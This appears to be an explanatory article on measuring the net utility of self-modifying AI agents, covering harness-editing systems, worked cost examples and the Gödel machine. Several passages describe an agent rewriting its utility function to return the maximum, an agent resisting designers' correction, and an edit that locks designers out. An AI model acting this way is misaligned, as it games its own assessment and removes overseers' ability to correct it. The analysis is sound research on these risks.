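# Defining and Measuring Net Utility for Self-Modifying AI Agents

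## Self-modifying agents and how they decide to keep a change

A self-modifying agent is an AI system that can change the code, prompts, tools or weights that determine its later behaviour. Researchers have discussed such systems since the 1960s, but for a long time mainly in theory. They became practical once language models could write working software. An agent built around a language model is mostly software, so a model that can repair other people's programs can also edit the program that runs it.

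After each edit, the modified version of the agent must either replace the old one or be discarded. This decision should depend on the net utility of the change, which is the expected utility of adopting it minus that of the stated alternative (usually keeping the old version), counting losses, costs and later effects. Nobody observes net utility directly, and most current systems run a test and compare scores instead.

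### What an agent can change

A language model by itself only turns text into more text. Its weights, the numbers set in training, determine the output. To turn the model into an agent, engineers wrap it in a program that gives it a task, carries out the actions it outputs, feeds back the results and eventually stops. This program, called the harness, consists of the prompts, code, tools and control logic around the model, and it can change while the model stays fixed. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) divides a harness into four editable parts. One manages how much of the model's history is included in its input, one controls turns and planning, one is the interface through which the model acts, and one runs checks before the agent marks a task as finished.

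A coding agent that fixes reported bugs in large software projects has to find the relevant function before it can fix anything. Suppose its search tool returns every line that contains the function's name. In a big project that can mean hundreds of lines, which crowd the limited amount of text the model can read at once. The agent reads the logs of its failed runs, traces several failures to these long results, and writes a replacement tool that parses the source files and returns only the line that defines the function. This changes the agent's harness but not the model's weights. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) reports almost exactly this event. In its ninth round of self-editing, the paper's system, SICA, wrote itself a tool that locates definitions from the parsed structure of the code.

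An agent can also change its weights by training. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, give the example of a learning loop that proposes a lower learning rate (the size of the steps in which training adjusts the weights), trains a copy of the current model at that rate, and finds higher accuracy on its development data. The change to adopt could be either the trained copy, which is a fixed set of weights, or the lower rate as a standing rule for future training runs. The difference matters because evidence that one trained copy is good does not show that the rule will produce good copies next time.

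Most recent systems don't change the model's weights. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) explains that editing a harness needs no retraining, works even when a company offers its model only as a remote service, and produces changes that people can read and compare with the previous version. Computation is another major reason. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that could rewrite their own training scripts, but leaves the idea to future work because of the computation it would take.

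### The loop

The incumbent is the version of the agent now in use. The candidate is the modified version proposed to replace it, and adoption is the decision to replace the incumbent with the candidate. Most systems go through some variant of the following round.

1. The incumbent works on a set of tasks, and the surrounding software records each run: what the model wrote, which tools it called, whether the result passed.
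2. A language model, often the one that powers the agent, reads the records and proposes a change. For the coding agent this is the new search tool.
3. The change goes into a copy of the harness. The copy is the candidate, and the incumbent stays as it was.
4. The candidate runs on test tasks, and an evaluator scores it against the incumbent.
5. A rule looks at the scores. If the candidate passes, it becomes the incumbent; if it fails, nothing changes.

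*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a process in which an adopted candidate handles users' tasks from then on and also generates the next round of modifications. A bad adoption can therefore harm both the work done for users and later modifications.

Systems differ a good deal in the fifth step. According to *RRSI* (2026), a paper on restraining this kind of search, most methods score the candidates on the same tasks whose records prompted them, then keep the one that scores highest. *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rule. It divides the tasks into two sets, and the model that proposes edits sees records from the first set only. A candidate passes if its success rate falls on neither set and rises on at least one. When several candidates pass in the same round, the system merges their edits.

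This rule compares only totals, so a candidate passes if it solves ten new tasks but fails nine that it used to solve. In principle, a candidate whose whole lead is due to luck can pass too. Wei and colleagues point out that the second set is also less independent than it sounds, because the system reuses it in every round to decide what to keep.

SICA has no rejection step of this kind. It stores every version in an archive with its results and uses the best performer so far to write the next one. Cai and colleagues mention a system called MOSS that edits the source code of agents in production, asks the user for approval before it deploys a change, and rolls back if the new version fails its health checks. Whether a person or a program makes the decision, the version being tested should have no influence over its final assessment. Wei and colleagues include this requirement in their definition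 of the process. A candidate may revise its own internal checks, but it must not be able to alter the final assessment, including the records that determine the result.

### Scores, utilities and chance

The usual test is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that are scored automatically. A very common one is SWE-bench Verified, in which the agent receives a software repository and a description of a problem to solve by changing the code. The score is the share of problems solved.

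A utility function is a rule that assigns a number to outcomes, so that a higher number means a better outcome. It can simply be the benchmark score. Robeyns and colleagues use a richer one, which also counts money and time:

U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost / 10 dollars) + 0.25 × (1 − time / 300 seconds)

Cost and time here are measured per problem and capped at 10 dollars and 300 seconds, and a run that hits the time limit gets half the sum. Below these caps, saving one dollar per problem raises U by 0.025, as does saving thirty seconds per problem or solving five more problems in every hundred. The weights reflect the judgement of the people who set them, and different weights could have led SICA to build on different versions.

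An agent succeeds on some runs and fails on others, so it is sensible to compare expected value, the average of all possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Suppose three in ten of the bugs that reach the coding agent are easy, and it fixes nine in ten of those and one in five of the rest. Its expected success rate is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 41 per cent. In real use, nobody knows these proportions. *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses separate symbols for expected utility over the whole distribution of tasks, which is the goal, and average utility over a sample of tasks, which a program can compute and so optimises instead.

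The gap between the sample average and the expected value is sampling error. Part of it comes from which tasks happened to be in the benchmark. Another part comes from the model, whose output varies from run to run even when the task and the harness are the same. Repeating the runs reduces only this second part.

Suppose the coding agent's benchmark has 50 tasks, and the agent solves 20 with the old search tool and 23 with the new one. The candidate, which uses the new tool, solves seven tasks that the incumbent failed and fails four that the incumbent solved, so eleven results changed. If the new tool made no difference and a coin toss decided each of those eleven results, seven or more would still favour the candidate about 27 per cent of the time. The gain of three tasks is therefore weak evidence that the new tool is better.

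SICA's own scores varied much more than this. On the same 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified, versions 12, 13 and 14 scored 44, 27 and 53 per cent. Some of that variation may come from real damage in version 13 and real repair in version 14, but one reported score per version is not enough to tell how much.

### From proof to benchmark scores

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) set a strict early standard for keeping a change. It describes a program that rewrites itself only after proving that making the rewrite now has higher utility than leaving its code as it is. Later researchers have mostly defined their work by how far it departs from this requirement.

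Twenty years later, language models made plausible changes easy to generate, and the standard of evidence dropped. In STOP, a short program called the improver prompts a language model for better versions of a piece of code and keeps the one with the highest utility. It then does the same to its own code. Zelikman and colleagues say they do not try to prove the resulting changes optimal. Instead, they measured performance on new instances of a small algorithmic puzzle. With GPT-4 as the model, average performance rose over the first few rounds of self-improvement. With the weaker GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, it fell under the same loop, an early warning that a system can follow a self-improvement procedure and get worse.

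*Promptbreeder* (2023) evolved both its prompts and the instructions for varying them, but kept its evaluation method fixed. *Gödel Agent* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) took its name from Schmidhuber's Gödel machine but dropped the requirement to prove that a change is beneficial. The agent reads and rewrites its own code while running, including the code that does the rewriting, and uses measured performance as its guide. Full coding agents followed. In 2025, SICA improved from 17 to 53 per cent on its 50 SWE-bench problems. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which keeps an archive of its past versions and can branch from any of them, improved from 20 to 50 per cent on its own selection from the same benchmark.

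Far more papers appeared in 2026 than before, nearly all of them about harnesses. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) dates the shift of focus to that year. Shah and Kathrotia, whose overview compares more than a dozen systems, see this work as a third generation of harness design. In the first generation, engineers read failed runs and fixed the harness by hand. In the second, programs tuned prompts and workflows but treated the code that runs each agent as fixed. In the third, that code can change too.

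The reported gains are large. *Self-Harness* tested three models on three benchmarks, and in all nine pairings the final harness beat the initial one on both sets of tasks. However, the initial harness was deliberately minimal, which left a lot of room for improvement.

Because gains are so easy to report, some of the debate has shifted to the rule for deciding whether to keep a change. Cai and colleagues start from the worry that an agent may get better at tasks it used to fail and worse at tasks it used to solve. Wei and colleagues propose using "self-evolution" for the process of updating and "self-improvement" only for a gain that a comparison has established.

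### Net benefit and benchmark gain

In the abstract of the Darwin Gödel Machine paper, Zhang and colleagues say that proving most changes "net beneficial" is impossible in practice. This is a practical judgement, not a theorem, and they qualify it in the body of the paper with the words "without restrictive assumptions about the system". They give the example of a code search tool for a coding agent. Whether the tool helps depends on the model's training and the tasks at hand, even if the benefit seems obvious. To prove that the tool is beneficial, one would need a formal account of how the model behaves when its search results get shorter and of the bugs that users will report next month. Wu and colleagues similarly think that formal reasoning can handle chance, but that it is hard to obtain the required model and proof for a change to a complex learning system.

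The Darwin Gödel Machine tests its changes on coding benchmarks instead of requiring a proof that each change is worth making, all things considered. This is reasonable, but a higher benchmark score doesn't establish that a change is worth making overall.

For the coding agent, benchmark score and net utility can easily differ. Its new tool gained three tasks on the benchmark, but four tasks that used to work now fail. If those four resemble what most users bring, the users are worse off. If the tool parses only Python, it does nothing for a C++ project, and a benchmark of Python projects will not reveal this. Robeyns and colleagues suggest that SICA's locator perhaps exploited the predominance of Python in their benchmarks. The score also leaves out the cost of finding the change, and the fifteen rounds of SICA's main run cost about $7,000 in model fees. Nor does it include the effects on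 later versions when the agent uses its new tool to edit itself again.

SICA's results with the locator tool show how hard it is to judge whether a change helped. From version 8 to version 9, which added the locator, the score for finding definitions rose from 33 to 40 per cent and the SWE-bench score from 27 to 47. File editing fell from 93 to 88 per cent and competition-style programming from 64 to 61. Average cost per problem stayed at 2.03 dollars. But version 4 had already scored 38 per cent on SWE-bench without the locator, so part of the 20-point rise may be recovery from a bad run.

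Zhang and colleagues call benchmark gains "necessary but insufficient" as indicators of general AI development, but a change can increase net utility without a benchmark gain. A change that halves the cost of every task and leaves the score the same is probably worth keeping, but a rule that accepts only higher scores would reject it.

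## What net utility has to count

Written as a formula, net utility is a difference between two futures:

net utility = E[U | adopt the candidate] − E[U | take the alternative]

where U is the utility function and E stands for expected value.

The formula requires choosing an alternative to compare the change against, a mix of tasks, a period to count over, the costs to include and a utility function. Two people who agree on every test result can still disagree about whether a change is worth making if they chose any of these differently.

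### Failed tasks and retained tasks

Task performance is the easiest part of the difference to make exact. Cai and colleagues give every output a reward between 0 and 1. They write V(A, t) for the average reward that agent A earns on task t over repeated runs, and J(A) for the average of V over the tasks that users bring. A separate check marks each output as a failure or not, and Z is the share of the incumbent's outputs that fail. The change in expected reward then splits into two parts:

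J(candidate) − J(incumbent) = Z × (average change in V on failed tasks) + (1 − Z) × (average change in V on retained tasks)

Retained tasks are those the incumbent already does well. If the incumbent fails a task with probability ψ, a share ψ of the change on that task goes to the first term and a share 1 − ψ goes to the second. These shares add up to 1, so the two terms together count the whole change exactly once. A poor failure check shifts some of the change from one term to the other but doesn't change the total. The comparison assumes that both agents face the same mix of tasks.

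Because an agent's results vary from run to run, one task can belong partly to the failed group and partly to the retained group. Suppose the incumbent solves a task seven times in ten and the candidate solves it nine times in ten, a gain of 0.2. The incumbent fails three times in ten, so three tenths of the gain (0.06) counts as improvement on failed tasks and the other 0.14 as improvement on retained tasks.

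This makes it risky to sort tasks by a single run and then count how many the candidate "fixed". An incumbent that solves each of twenty tasks half the time will solve about ten in one run. If the same agent is run again, it will solve about five of the ten it failed before and fail about five of the ten it solved. Someone who looked only at the earlier failures would see five fixes, even though the agent hadn't changed. Cai and colleagues therefore run both agents afresh on the test tasks instead of using the old failures to measure the incumbent.

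The identity also implies that, as an agent improves, a lower rate of regression is enough to cancel an edit's gains. If an agent fails half its tasks, an edit that fixes a fifth of the failures adds 10 percentage points, and it would have to break a fifth of the tasks the agent already solves to cancel that gain. If the agent fails only one task in ten, fixing a fifth of the failures adds 2 points, and breaking about 2.2 per cent of the solved tasks cancels the gain.

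### A gain of six that comes to minus one

Suppose the coding agent gets 100 bugs and the incumbent solves 50. A candidate solves 10 of the 50 bugs the incumbent missed but fails on 4 of the 50 it solved. If results don't vary between runs, the identity gives 0.5 × 0.20 − 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.06, or six more bugs solved per hundred.

The candidate also makes more calls to the language model, which adds one dollar per task, or 100 dollars per hundred tasks. Finding and testing the edit cost 400 dollars. The team expects to run this version on 1,000 tasks before replacing it, so that cost comes to 40 dollars per hundred tasks.

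Subtracting dollar costs from a gain in solved tasks requires a price per task. Robeyns and colleagues' utility formula for SICA implies a price of $20, because saving a dollar on each of 100 tasks raises utility as much as solving five more. At that price, the extra running cost equals 5 tasks and the share of search and testing costs equals 2, so the gain of 6 tasks becomes a net loss of 1.

The dollar value of a solved problem is a side effect of how the formula is built. If SICA's designers had kept the same weights but capped the cost term at 20 dollars per problem instead of 10, a solved problem would have been worth 40 dollars, and the same edit would have increased net utility.

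The table varies three quantities that the test does not specify. The second column gives the harm of breaking a task as a multiple of the benefit of fixing one.

| Worth of a solved task | Harm of a broken task | Tasks before replacement | Sum per 100 tasks | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 1 | 1,000 | 10 − 4 − 5 − 2 | −1 |
| $50 | 1 | 1,000 | 10 − 4 − 2 − 0.8 | +3.2 |
| $50 | 2 | 1,000 | 10 − 8 − 2 − 0.8 | −0.8 |
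| $20 | 1 | 10,000 | 10 − 4 − 5 − 0.2 | +0.8 |
| $10 | 1 | 10,000 | 10 − 4 − 10 − 0.4 | −4.4 |

The 10 and the 4 come from test runs, and the dollar costs come from invoices. Neither source shows how much a solved bug is worth to the people who wanted it solved, or whether a broken task should count double. Counting it double is reasonable if users have stopped checking work that the agent used to get right. With the first row's other assumptions, the edit breaks even when a solved task is worth about 23 dollars. A team that has never estimated the value of a solved task may not know whether it is above or below that amount.

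The reward that Cai and colleagues use covers only task performance. A proof that J has increased therefore leaves out running and search costs unless the reward includes them.

### Compared with what, and for how long

The minus 1 is the value of adopting the candidate relative to never having searched for one, which is the right comparison for a team deciding whether to start the search. Once the search is over, the 400 dollars are spent whether or not the team adopts the candidate, so they drop out of the subtraction. Adopting the candidate is then worth 6 − 5 = +1 task per hundred compared with discarding it, so the team can be right to keep it even if it regrets the search.

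Adoption can also be compared with continuing to search. Suppose another round would again use the equivalent of 2 tasks per hundred and has an even chance of producing an edit with the same gain of 6 and no extra running overhead. If the round fails, the team adopts the candidate it already has. Continuing to search is then worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 1 − 2 = 1.5, while adopting now and stopping is worth 1, so adoption has a net utility of −0.5 relative to searching. If the team can use the candidate while it searches, it does not have to choose between adopting and searching.

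The same edit, with the same test results and prices, has a net utility of −1, +1 or −0.5, depending on the alternative it is compared with. A claim that a change has positive net utility is incomplete without that alternative.

The period matters because the search cost is incurred once, while running costs recur with every task. The edit gains 1 task per hundred after running costs, and the search used the equivalent of 20 tasks, so the edit breaks even after 2,000 tasks. If a new version of the underlying model makes the edit obsolete after 500 tasks, it never breaks even. A longer period also includes the edit's effects on the agent's later edits. Cai and colleagues construct two cases in which the first gains are identical but only one agent ever improves again.

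### Which tasks

The 100 bugs represent the tasks users will bring, so the result depends on the mix. Suppose the four bugs that the incumbent fixed and the candidate doesn't are of a kind three times as common in real use as in the sample. The losses then count as 12 against gains of 10, and the candidate solves fewer tasks than the incumbent even before costs are counted.

Cai and colleagues work out how much this kind of mismatch can matter. Let η be the largest gap between an agent's expected reward on the test's task mix and on the real one, across all agents that might be in use after the decision. The test can overstate the candidate's reward by up to η and understate the incumbent's by up to η, so a gain of g in the test guarantees a gain of only g − 2η in use. The 6-point gain is therefore certain to remain a gain only if the test is off by less than 3 points for both versions.

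Users may also change what they ask for once the agent changes. Suppose the incumbent solves 50 per cent of today's tasks and the candidate would solve 56 per cent of them. After adoption, people notice the improvement and start to bring harder bugs, and the candidate's success rate settles at 48 per cent. The change is a gain of 6 points on today's tasks, but a loss of 2 points when each version is measured on the tasks it attracts. Cai and colleagues define both quantities and show that they can differ by at most the total-variation distance between the two task mixes, which is the largest difference between the mixes in the probability of any set of tasks. If adoption shifts no more than 5 per cent of the mix, a gain of 6 points on today's tasks remains a gain of at least 1 point.

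That bound is hard to use because the second mix doesn't exist until the agent is deployed, so someone has to estimate the shift beforehand. It is also doubtful that the 48 per cent shows any harm. People may bring harder bugs because solving them is worth more. A reward that values every solved task equally doesn't account for this, and a better utility function would weight tasks by what they are worth to the people who bring them.

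Averages also don't show who bears the losses. If the average change across retained tasks is δ, a group that makes up a share w of those tasks can still see a change of δ / w. In the example, the four broken bugs are 8 per cent of the retained tasks, and the average change there is 0.08. If all four come from a single customer with no other tasks in the set, that customer has lost everything the agent used to do for them. The net figure would be the same if the damage were spread thinly over fifty customers. Anyone who thinks the two cases differ needs a utility function that distinguishes them.

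### Whose utility function judges

Even a fixed utility function is only a stand-in for what its designers want. Cai and colleagues include this gap in their theory. If the reward never differs from the designers' ideal utility by more than ε on any output, a gain of g in reward guarantees a gain of at least g − 2ε in ideal utility. This condition is hard to meet because it must hold for every output the agent might produce, including outputs that become possible only after an edit.

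Measuring net utility is harder when the edit changes the utility function itself, because the subtraction only makes sense if the same function scores both versions. Suppose the coding agent's utility function is a few lines of code that it can edit, and a candidate replaces them with one line that returns 1 for every outcome. If the incumbent's utility was 0.41 and each version is scored by its own function, the comparison shows a gain of 0.59 even though the candidate solves no additional bugs. Under the old function, the candidate has gained nothing and has lost its reason to fix bugs.

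The usual answer is to evaluate changes with the agent's present utility function. Steve Omohundro argued informally in 2008 that an intelligent system will tend to preserve its goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if its later versions share them. Hibbard (2012) proved a version of this in *Model-based Utility Functions*. In his model, the agent uses its history so far to choose an action together with the policy (the rule for choosing actions) that it will follow from then on. It picks the pair with the highest expected utility, using its present utility function and discounting later utility. Hibbard proves that such an agent never switches to a different policy, and so never changes its utility function.

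The argument is by contradiction. If switching were strictly better, the new policy would have to outperform the old one at some later point in the history. But the old policy, by definition, chooses the best available pair at every point, so nothing can outperform it. Hibbard has to assume that the discount rate is constant, that the environment can neither read nor alter the agent's program, and that the agent changes policy only for a strict improvement. He notes that his result agrees with Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which can rewrite its utility function only after proving the rewrite "useful according to the present utility function".

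An agent that judges changes to itself by looking ahead with its present beliefs can't see the benefit of better beliefs, because its forecasts come from the beliefs in question. Hibbard says that the agent has to assess its model of the world by how well the model fits past experience, which he treats as ordinary learning rather than self-modification.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) examines what happens when an agent judges its future in other ways. It compares three kinds of agent, all free to make any modification at any time.

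- The hedonistic agent scores each future moment with the utility function it will have at that moment. Its best plan is to install a function that always returns the maximum.
- The ignorant agent scores the future with its present function but predicts that its present policy will go on choosing its actions, whatever it does to itself. It is indifferent to self-modification and may damage itself by accident.
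- The realistic agent uses its present function and also predicts correctly that a modified policy will choose its later actions. Every policy it switches to acts as well as the original would have, by the standard of the original utility function.

Their example is a chess program that plays by typing moves into a text interface. A bug lets it type a command that resets its utility function to a constant 1. The hedonistic agent types the command. The realistic agent leaves the bug alone, because it foresees that a version of itself content with any position will lose games, which is bad according to its current utility function.

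This improves on Hibbard's result in one respect, because Hibbard had to assume that the agent breaks ties in favour of staying as it is. Everitt and colleagues let it break ties however it likes and prove that every optimal policy makes only harmless modifications. But they still make strong assumptions, namely that the agent's first policy is exactly optimal, that the agent knows what each modification would do, and that neither its beliefs nor its utility function depend on the modifications themselves. They also acknowledge that the theorem does not cover an agent that leaves its utility function intact but tampers with the chessboard program that supplies its input.

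To measure net utility, we should evaluate the futures with and without the modification by the same utility function, and predict what the modified agent will actually do. This doesn't settle whose present function to use. Everitt and colleagues use the agent's original function and assume that it captures what people want from the agent. If the designers made a mistake in that function, correcting it has negative net utility by the old function and positive net utility by the one they meant to write. A similar problem arises when designers build an agent to refine its utility function as it learns. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent of this kind will want to turn itself into one that has stopped learning. Measuring net utility by the agent's present function would then favor keeping a function that the designers meant it to refine.

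### Agents that make errors

The agents in these proofs start with the best possible policy, so no self-modification can have positive net utility by their current utility function. Real agents modify themselves because they are far from optimal. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) showed in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* that the guarantee fails once the agent's choices can be slightly wrong.

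They keep the model of Everitt and colleagues but let the agent settle for a plan whose expected utility, judged from the start, falls short of the best by up to ε. Utility at each step lies between 0 and 1, and each further step into the future multiplies its weight by a discount factor γ. The most an agent can earn in total is therefore 1 / (1 − γ). The expected loss at step t, measured from that step onwards, can be as large as

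min(ε / γ^(t−1), 1 / (1 − γ))

up to a factor of γ. The first expression grows exponentially with t, and the second is the point at which the agent has nothing left to lose.

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, an agent can earn at most 100, so a permitted error of ε = 1 is one per cent. Suppose the agent considers a modification that keeps its behaviour perfect for 459 steps and makes it worthless from step 460 on. Discounted to the first step, the loss is 100 × 0.99^459, just under 1. This is within the permitted error, so the agent may accept the modification. Anyone who depends on the agent at step 460 loses the whole 100. An agent that can't modify itself, and whose choices at every step fall short by at most 1, would still be within 1 of the best at step 460.

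Heavier discounting speeds up the decline. With γ = 0.9 and the same error of one per cent of the maximum, the permitted loss is total by step 45.

Other imperfections are less dangerous. Tětek and colleagues also study agents that choose perfectly but have a slightly wrong utility function, wrong beliefs about the world or too much impatience. These agents also lose value, but the bound on their loss doesn't grow with time, because they keep choosing what is best by their nearly correct standards and see no advantage in drifting further. With γ = 0.99, an agent whose utility function is off by at most 0.01 at each step loses at most 2 of the 100, however long it runs. If the agent also makes any errors in choosing, the bound includes the exponential term again.

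How worrying this is depends on the discount rate. Measured from the start, the total loss never exceeds ε, and Tětek and colleagues accept that someone who really cares so little about the distant future has no reason to mind. The result matters when designers add a discount factor to make planning tractable but care about later users as much as present ones. The proof shows that such decline can happen in the worst case, not that it is typical, and the model leaves out people who notice the decline and restore an earlier version. Still, no agent built on a language model comes close to choosing perfectly, so the theorem of Everitt and colleagues gives no assurance about existing self-modifying agents.

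### Capability, benchmark score and safety

People often use these three as substitutes for net utility. Each can move in the opposite direction.

Capability is what an agent can do when conditions are favourable. Suppose the incumbent and the candidate each try to fix the same 100 bugs. Given ten attempts per bug, the incumbent gets at least one attempt right on 60 bugs and the candidate on 70. Given one attempt, the incumbent fixes 50 and the candidate 48. The candidate is more capable in the sense that it can find solutions the incumbent can't, but whether users benefit depends on conditions outside the agent. If the project can run ten attempts per bug and has tests that reliably identify a correct one, users get ten more fixed bugs with the candidate. Without such tests, they have to rely on a single attempt and get two fewer.

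A better agent can score lower on a benchmark that treats all failures alike. An incumbent might solve 50 of 100 bugs and submit wrong fixes for the other 50, while a candidate solves 47, submits 10 wrong fixes, and reports that it found no solution for the remaining 43. The candidate scores three points lower, but somebody has to review and reject each wrong fix. If each one subtracts a tenth of the value of a solved bug, net utility is 50 − 5 = 45 for the incumbent and 47 − 1 = 46 for the candidate. The benchmark doesn't record the loss from a wrong fix, but the candidate is better whenever that loss exceeds 7.5 per cent of the value of a solved bug.

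Safety covers the harm an agent might do and whether people can stop or correct it. Everitt and colleagues call their realistic agent's modifications safe, but they mean only that the modifications lose nothing as measured by the original utility function. They also warn that if the designers got that function wrong and try to change it, the agent will resist. For example, an edit that locks the designers out might gain 1 task per hundred if the function is right, because no mistaken correction can interrupt the agent's work, and lose the equivalent of 20 if the function is wrong, because nobody can repair it. Designers who see a one in ten chance that the function is wrong get 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1 and should reject the edit. An agent certain that its function is right gives the first outcome a probability of 1 and gets +1.

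## Defining net utility by proof in the Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is worth making. He fixed the alternative, the period, the costs and the utility function in advance. The machine is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed mathematical formulas that refer to themselves, because it similarly proves statements about its own code.

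Schmidhuber uses proofs rather than tests because the machine has only one life. Measuring the reward a program collects over a lifetime would take the machine's whole life, leaving no time to use the result. A proof can establish beforehand which of two futures is better, and checking a finished proof is quick.

### The machine and its utility function

The machine's life consists of steps numbered from 1 to T, and in each step the hardware carries out one elementary operation. T may be unknown. The state s is the entire content of the machine's memory, written as a string of bits, and Env is the state of the world around it. One part of the memory holds a clock, which Schmidhuber calls *time*, and other parts hold the latest input and output. The software, p, takes up another part. At first it contains two programs that share the computing time:

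- The initial problem solver deals with the environment. It can be any program that does something useful, such as a standard learning algorithm, and it doesn't have to be good.
- The proof searcher looks for a rewrite together with a proof that making it is worthwhile.

The proposed rewrite is a program that Schmidhuber calls *switchprog*. It can overwrite all of p, including the solver, the proof searcher and the utility function. It cannot overwrite a few parts of memory that belong to the hardware, such as the clock. Here p is the incumbent, and the software in place after switchprog runs is the candidate. If the coding agent were a Gödel machine, switchprog could be a short installer that replaces the old search tool with the new one.

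Utility is the total reward the machine can expect from now until the end of its life:

u(s, Env) = E_μ [ r(time) + r(time + 1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Here r(t) is the reward at step t, a number that the machine receives as part of its input. The sum runs from the present step to the last one. E stands for expected value, and the vertical bar means "given", so the formula averages over the futures that could follow from the present state of the machine and the world. The probability distribution μ determines how the world responds to the machine. μ may be unknown, but it belongs to a known set M of distributions. Designers can choose any other utility function they can write down formally, such as one that scores the worst case instead of the average.

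The period is therefore the machine's whole remaining life. Schmidhuber gives the example of a machine with a 100-year life that considers spending 10 years building faster hardware. If reward normally comes in at a constant rate and stops during construction, the new hardware is worth building only if it raises that rate by more than a ninth, because the other 90 years must bring in more reward than 100 years at the old rate.

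Computation, including proof search, counts against utility in two ways in this scheme. The designers can attach a penalty to every hardware instruction, and every step spent on computing is one that the machine can't spend on earning reward. In another of Schmidhuber's examples, the machine has to prove or disprove Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and gets a single reward of 1/t if it finishes at step t. Suppose the solver needs a million steps and is paused while the machine searches for rewrites. If a search of 100,000 steps finds a rewrite that halves the solver's work, the machine finishes at step 600,000 and earns a larger reward.

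If the search takes 600,000 steps, however, the machine finishes at step 1,100,000, later than if it had never searched. Adopting the rewrite is still right at that point, because without it the solver would finish at step 1,600,000. The formula starts its sum at the present step, so the steps already used for the search don't affect the comparison, just as the coding team's 400 dollars didn't once its search was over. A Gödel machine is therefore not guaranteed to do better than its initial solver would have done with all the computing time to itself.

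### The axioms

The searcher needs premises to prove anything about u, so the software contains axioms, which are statements the searcher can use without proving them. Schmidhuber sorts these axioms into six groups.

| Group | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | How each operation changes the memory | The pointer to the current instruction moves forward by 1 unless a certain bit signals a jump |
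| Rewards and costs | Which inputs count as reward, and what computing and acting cost | Total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular input bits are both 1 |
| Environment | How the world may respond to the machine's outputs | The current input always identifies the state of the world |
| Uncertainty and strings | Standard rules of arithmetic, probability and text manipulation | The rules for calculating an expected value |
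| Initial state | What the memory contained at the start, including p | Bits 7 to 9 were 010 |
| Utility | The goal | The formula for u |

Schmidhuber points out that p can contain a complete description of itself, since a program can contain instructions for printing its own text.

Designers have the most freedom in choosing the environment axioms. They can assume only that some computable distribution generates the machine's inputs, or go as far as assuming that the world is completely predictable. Stronger assumptions make more rewrites provable but are more likely to be wrong.

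### How the searcher looks for a proof

The searcher runs many small programs, which Schmidhuber calls proof techniques, that each try to write a proof. A proof technique can read any part of the memory but has only six special instructions for working on a proof. It can add an axiom, apply a rule of inference to two earlier theorems, or delete a theorem to save space. It can designate a piece of its own output as the new switchprog. It can also record the contents of part of the memory as a theorem, which is how information from the environment gets into proofs. The sixth instruction, *check*, tests whether the proof is finished. No instruction outside these six can alter the proof, so a proof technique can't insert an invalid step.

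The order of the search matters because there are far more proof techniques than the machine could run to completion. Schmidhuber assigns each proof technique w a probability P(w), which is lower for longer programs. The search goes through phases i = 1, 2, 3 and so on. In phase i, every technique with a probability of at least 2^−i runs for up to 2^i × P(w) steps, and the searcher then undoes its effects. Short techniques therefore start in earlier phases, but a long one that works will eventually get enough time to finish.

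Suppose the technique that works is ten instructions long, each chosen from 16, and needs about a million steps. Its probability is 16^−10, or 2^−40. The search first gives it a million steps in phase 60, and the phases through 60 can take about 2^61 steps in total, not counting the time for undoing. At a billion steps per second, that is about 73 years.

Schmidhuber proves that this search has an optimal order of complexity, meaning its total time is at most a constant multiple of the time the successful technique needs by itself. In the example, the constant is about two trillion. He sees such constants as a reason to let the machine rewrite its searcher, since it can prove theorems about the searcher too.

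### The target theorem

Before it can run switchprog, the machine has to prove a statement of the following form, which Schmidhuber calls the target theorem:

u[ s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 1), Env(t₁) ] > u[ s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 0), Env(t₁) ]

The switchbit is a bit of memory, initially 0, that determines whether switchprog will run. The time t₁ is a step in the near future, s(t₁) is the content of the memory at that step, and Env(t₁) is the state of the world at that step. The symbol ⊕ means "the same state, except that this bit has the value shown". The two sides therefore differ only in whether the machine makes the switch. Subtracting the right side from the left gives the net utility of the rewrite, and the target theorem holds exactly when that number is positive.

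The machine can't switch at the very moment it finds a proof, because it needs time to check the proof and get ready. When a proof technique calls *check*, the following happens:

1. The machine tests whether the last theorem in the proof has the form of the target theorem. If it doesn't, the search continues.
2. It tests whether enough time remains before t₁. If not, the search continues, because the theorem concerns a switch at t₁ and no other time.
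3. It sets the switchbit to 1 and waits until t₁ has passed.
4. It hands control to switchprog.

There is no other way to set the switchbit or to start switchprog.

"Not switching" in the target theorem means that p keeps running. Its utility therefore accounts for the reward the solver will earn, the resources the search will use, and any better rewrite the searcher might later find and adopt. This makes the comparison stricter than one with a frozen copy of the old version.

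Adopting the coding agent's edit and stopping was worth 1 task per hundred compared with discarding it, while another round of search was worth 1.5. A switchprog that installs the edit and deletes the proof searcher would therefore fail the target theorem. A switchprog that installs the same edit but leaves the searcher running can pass, because users benefit from the edit in the meantime and the machine can still find the later improvement.

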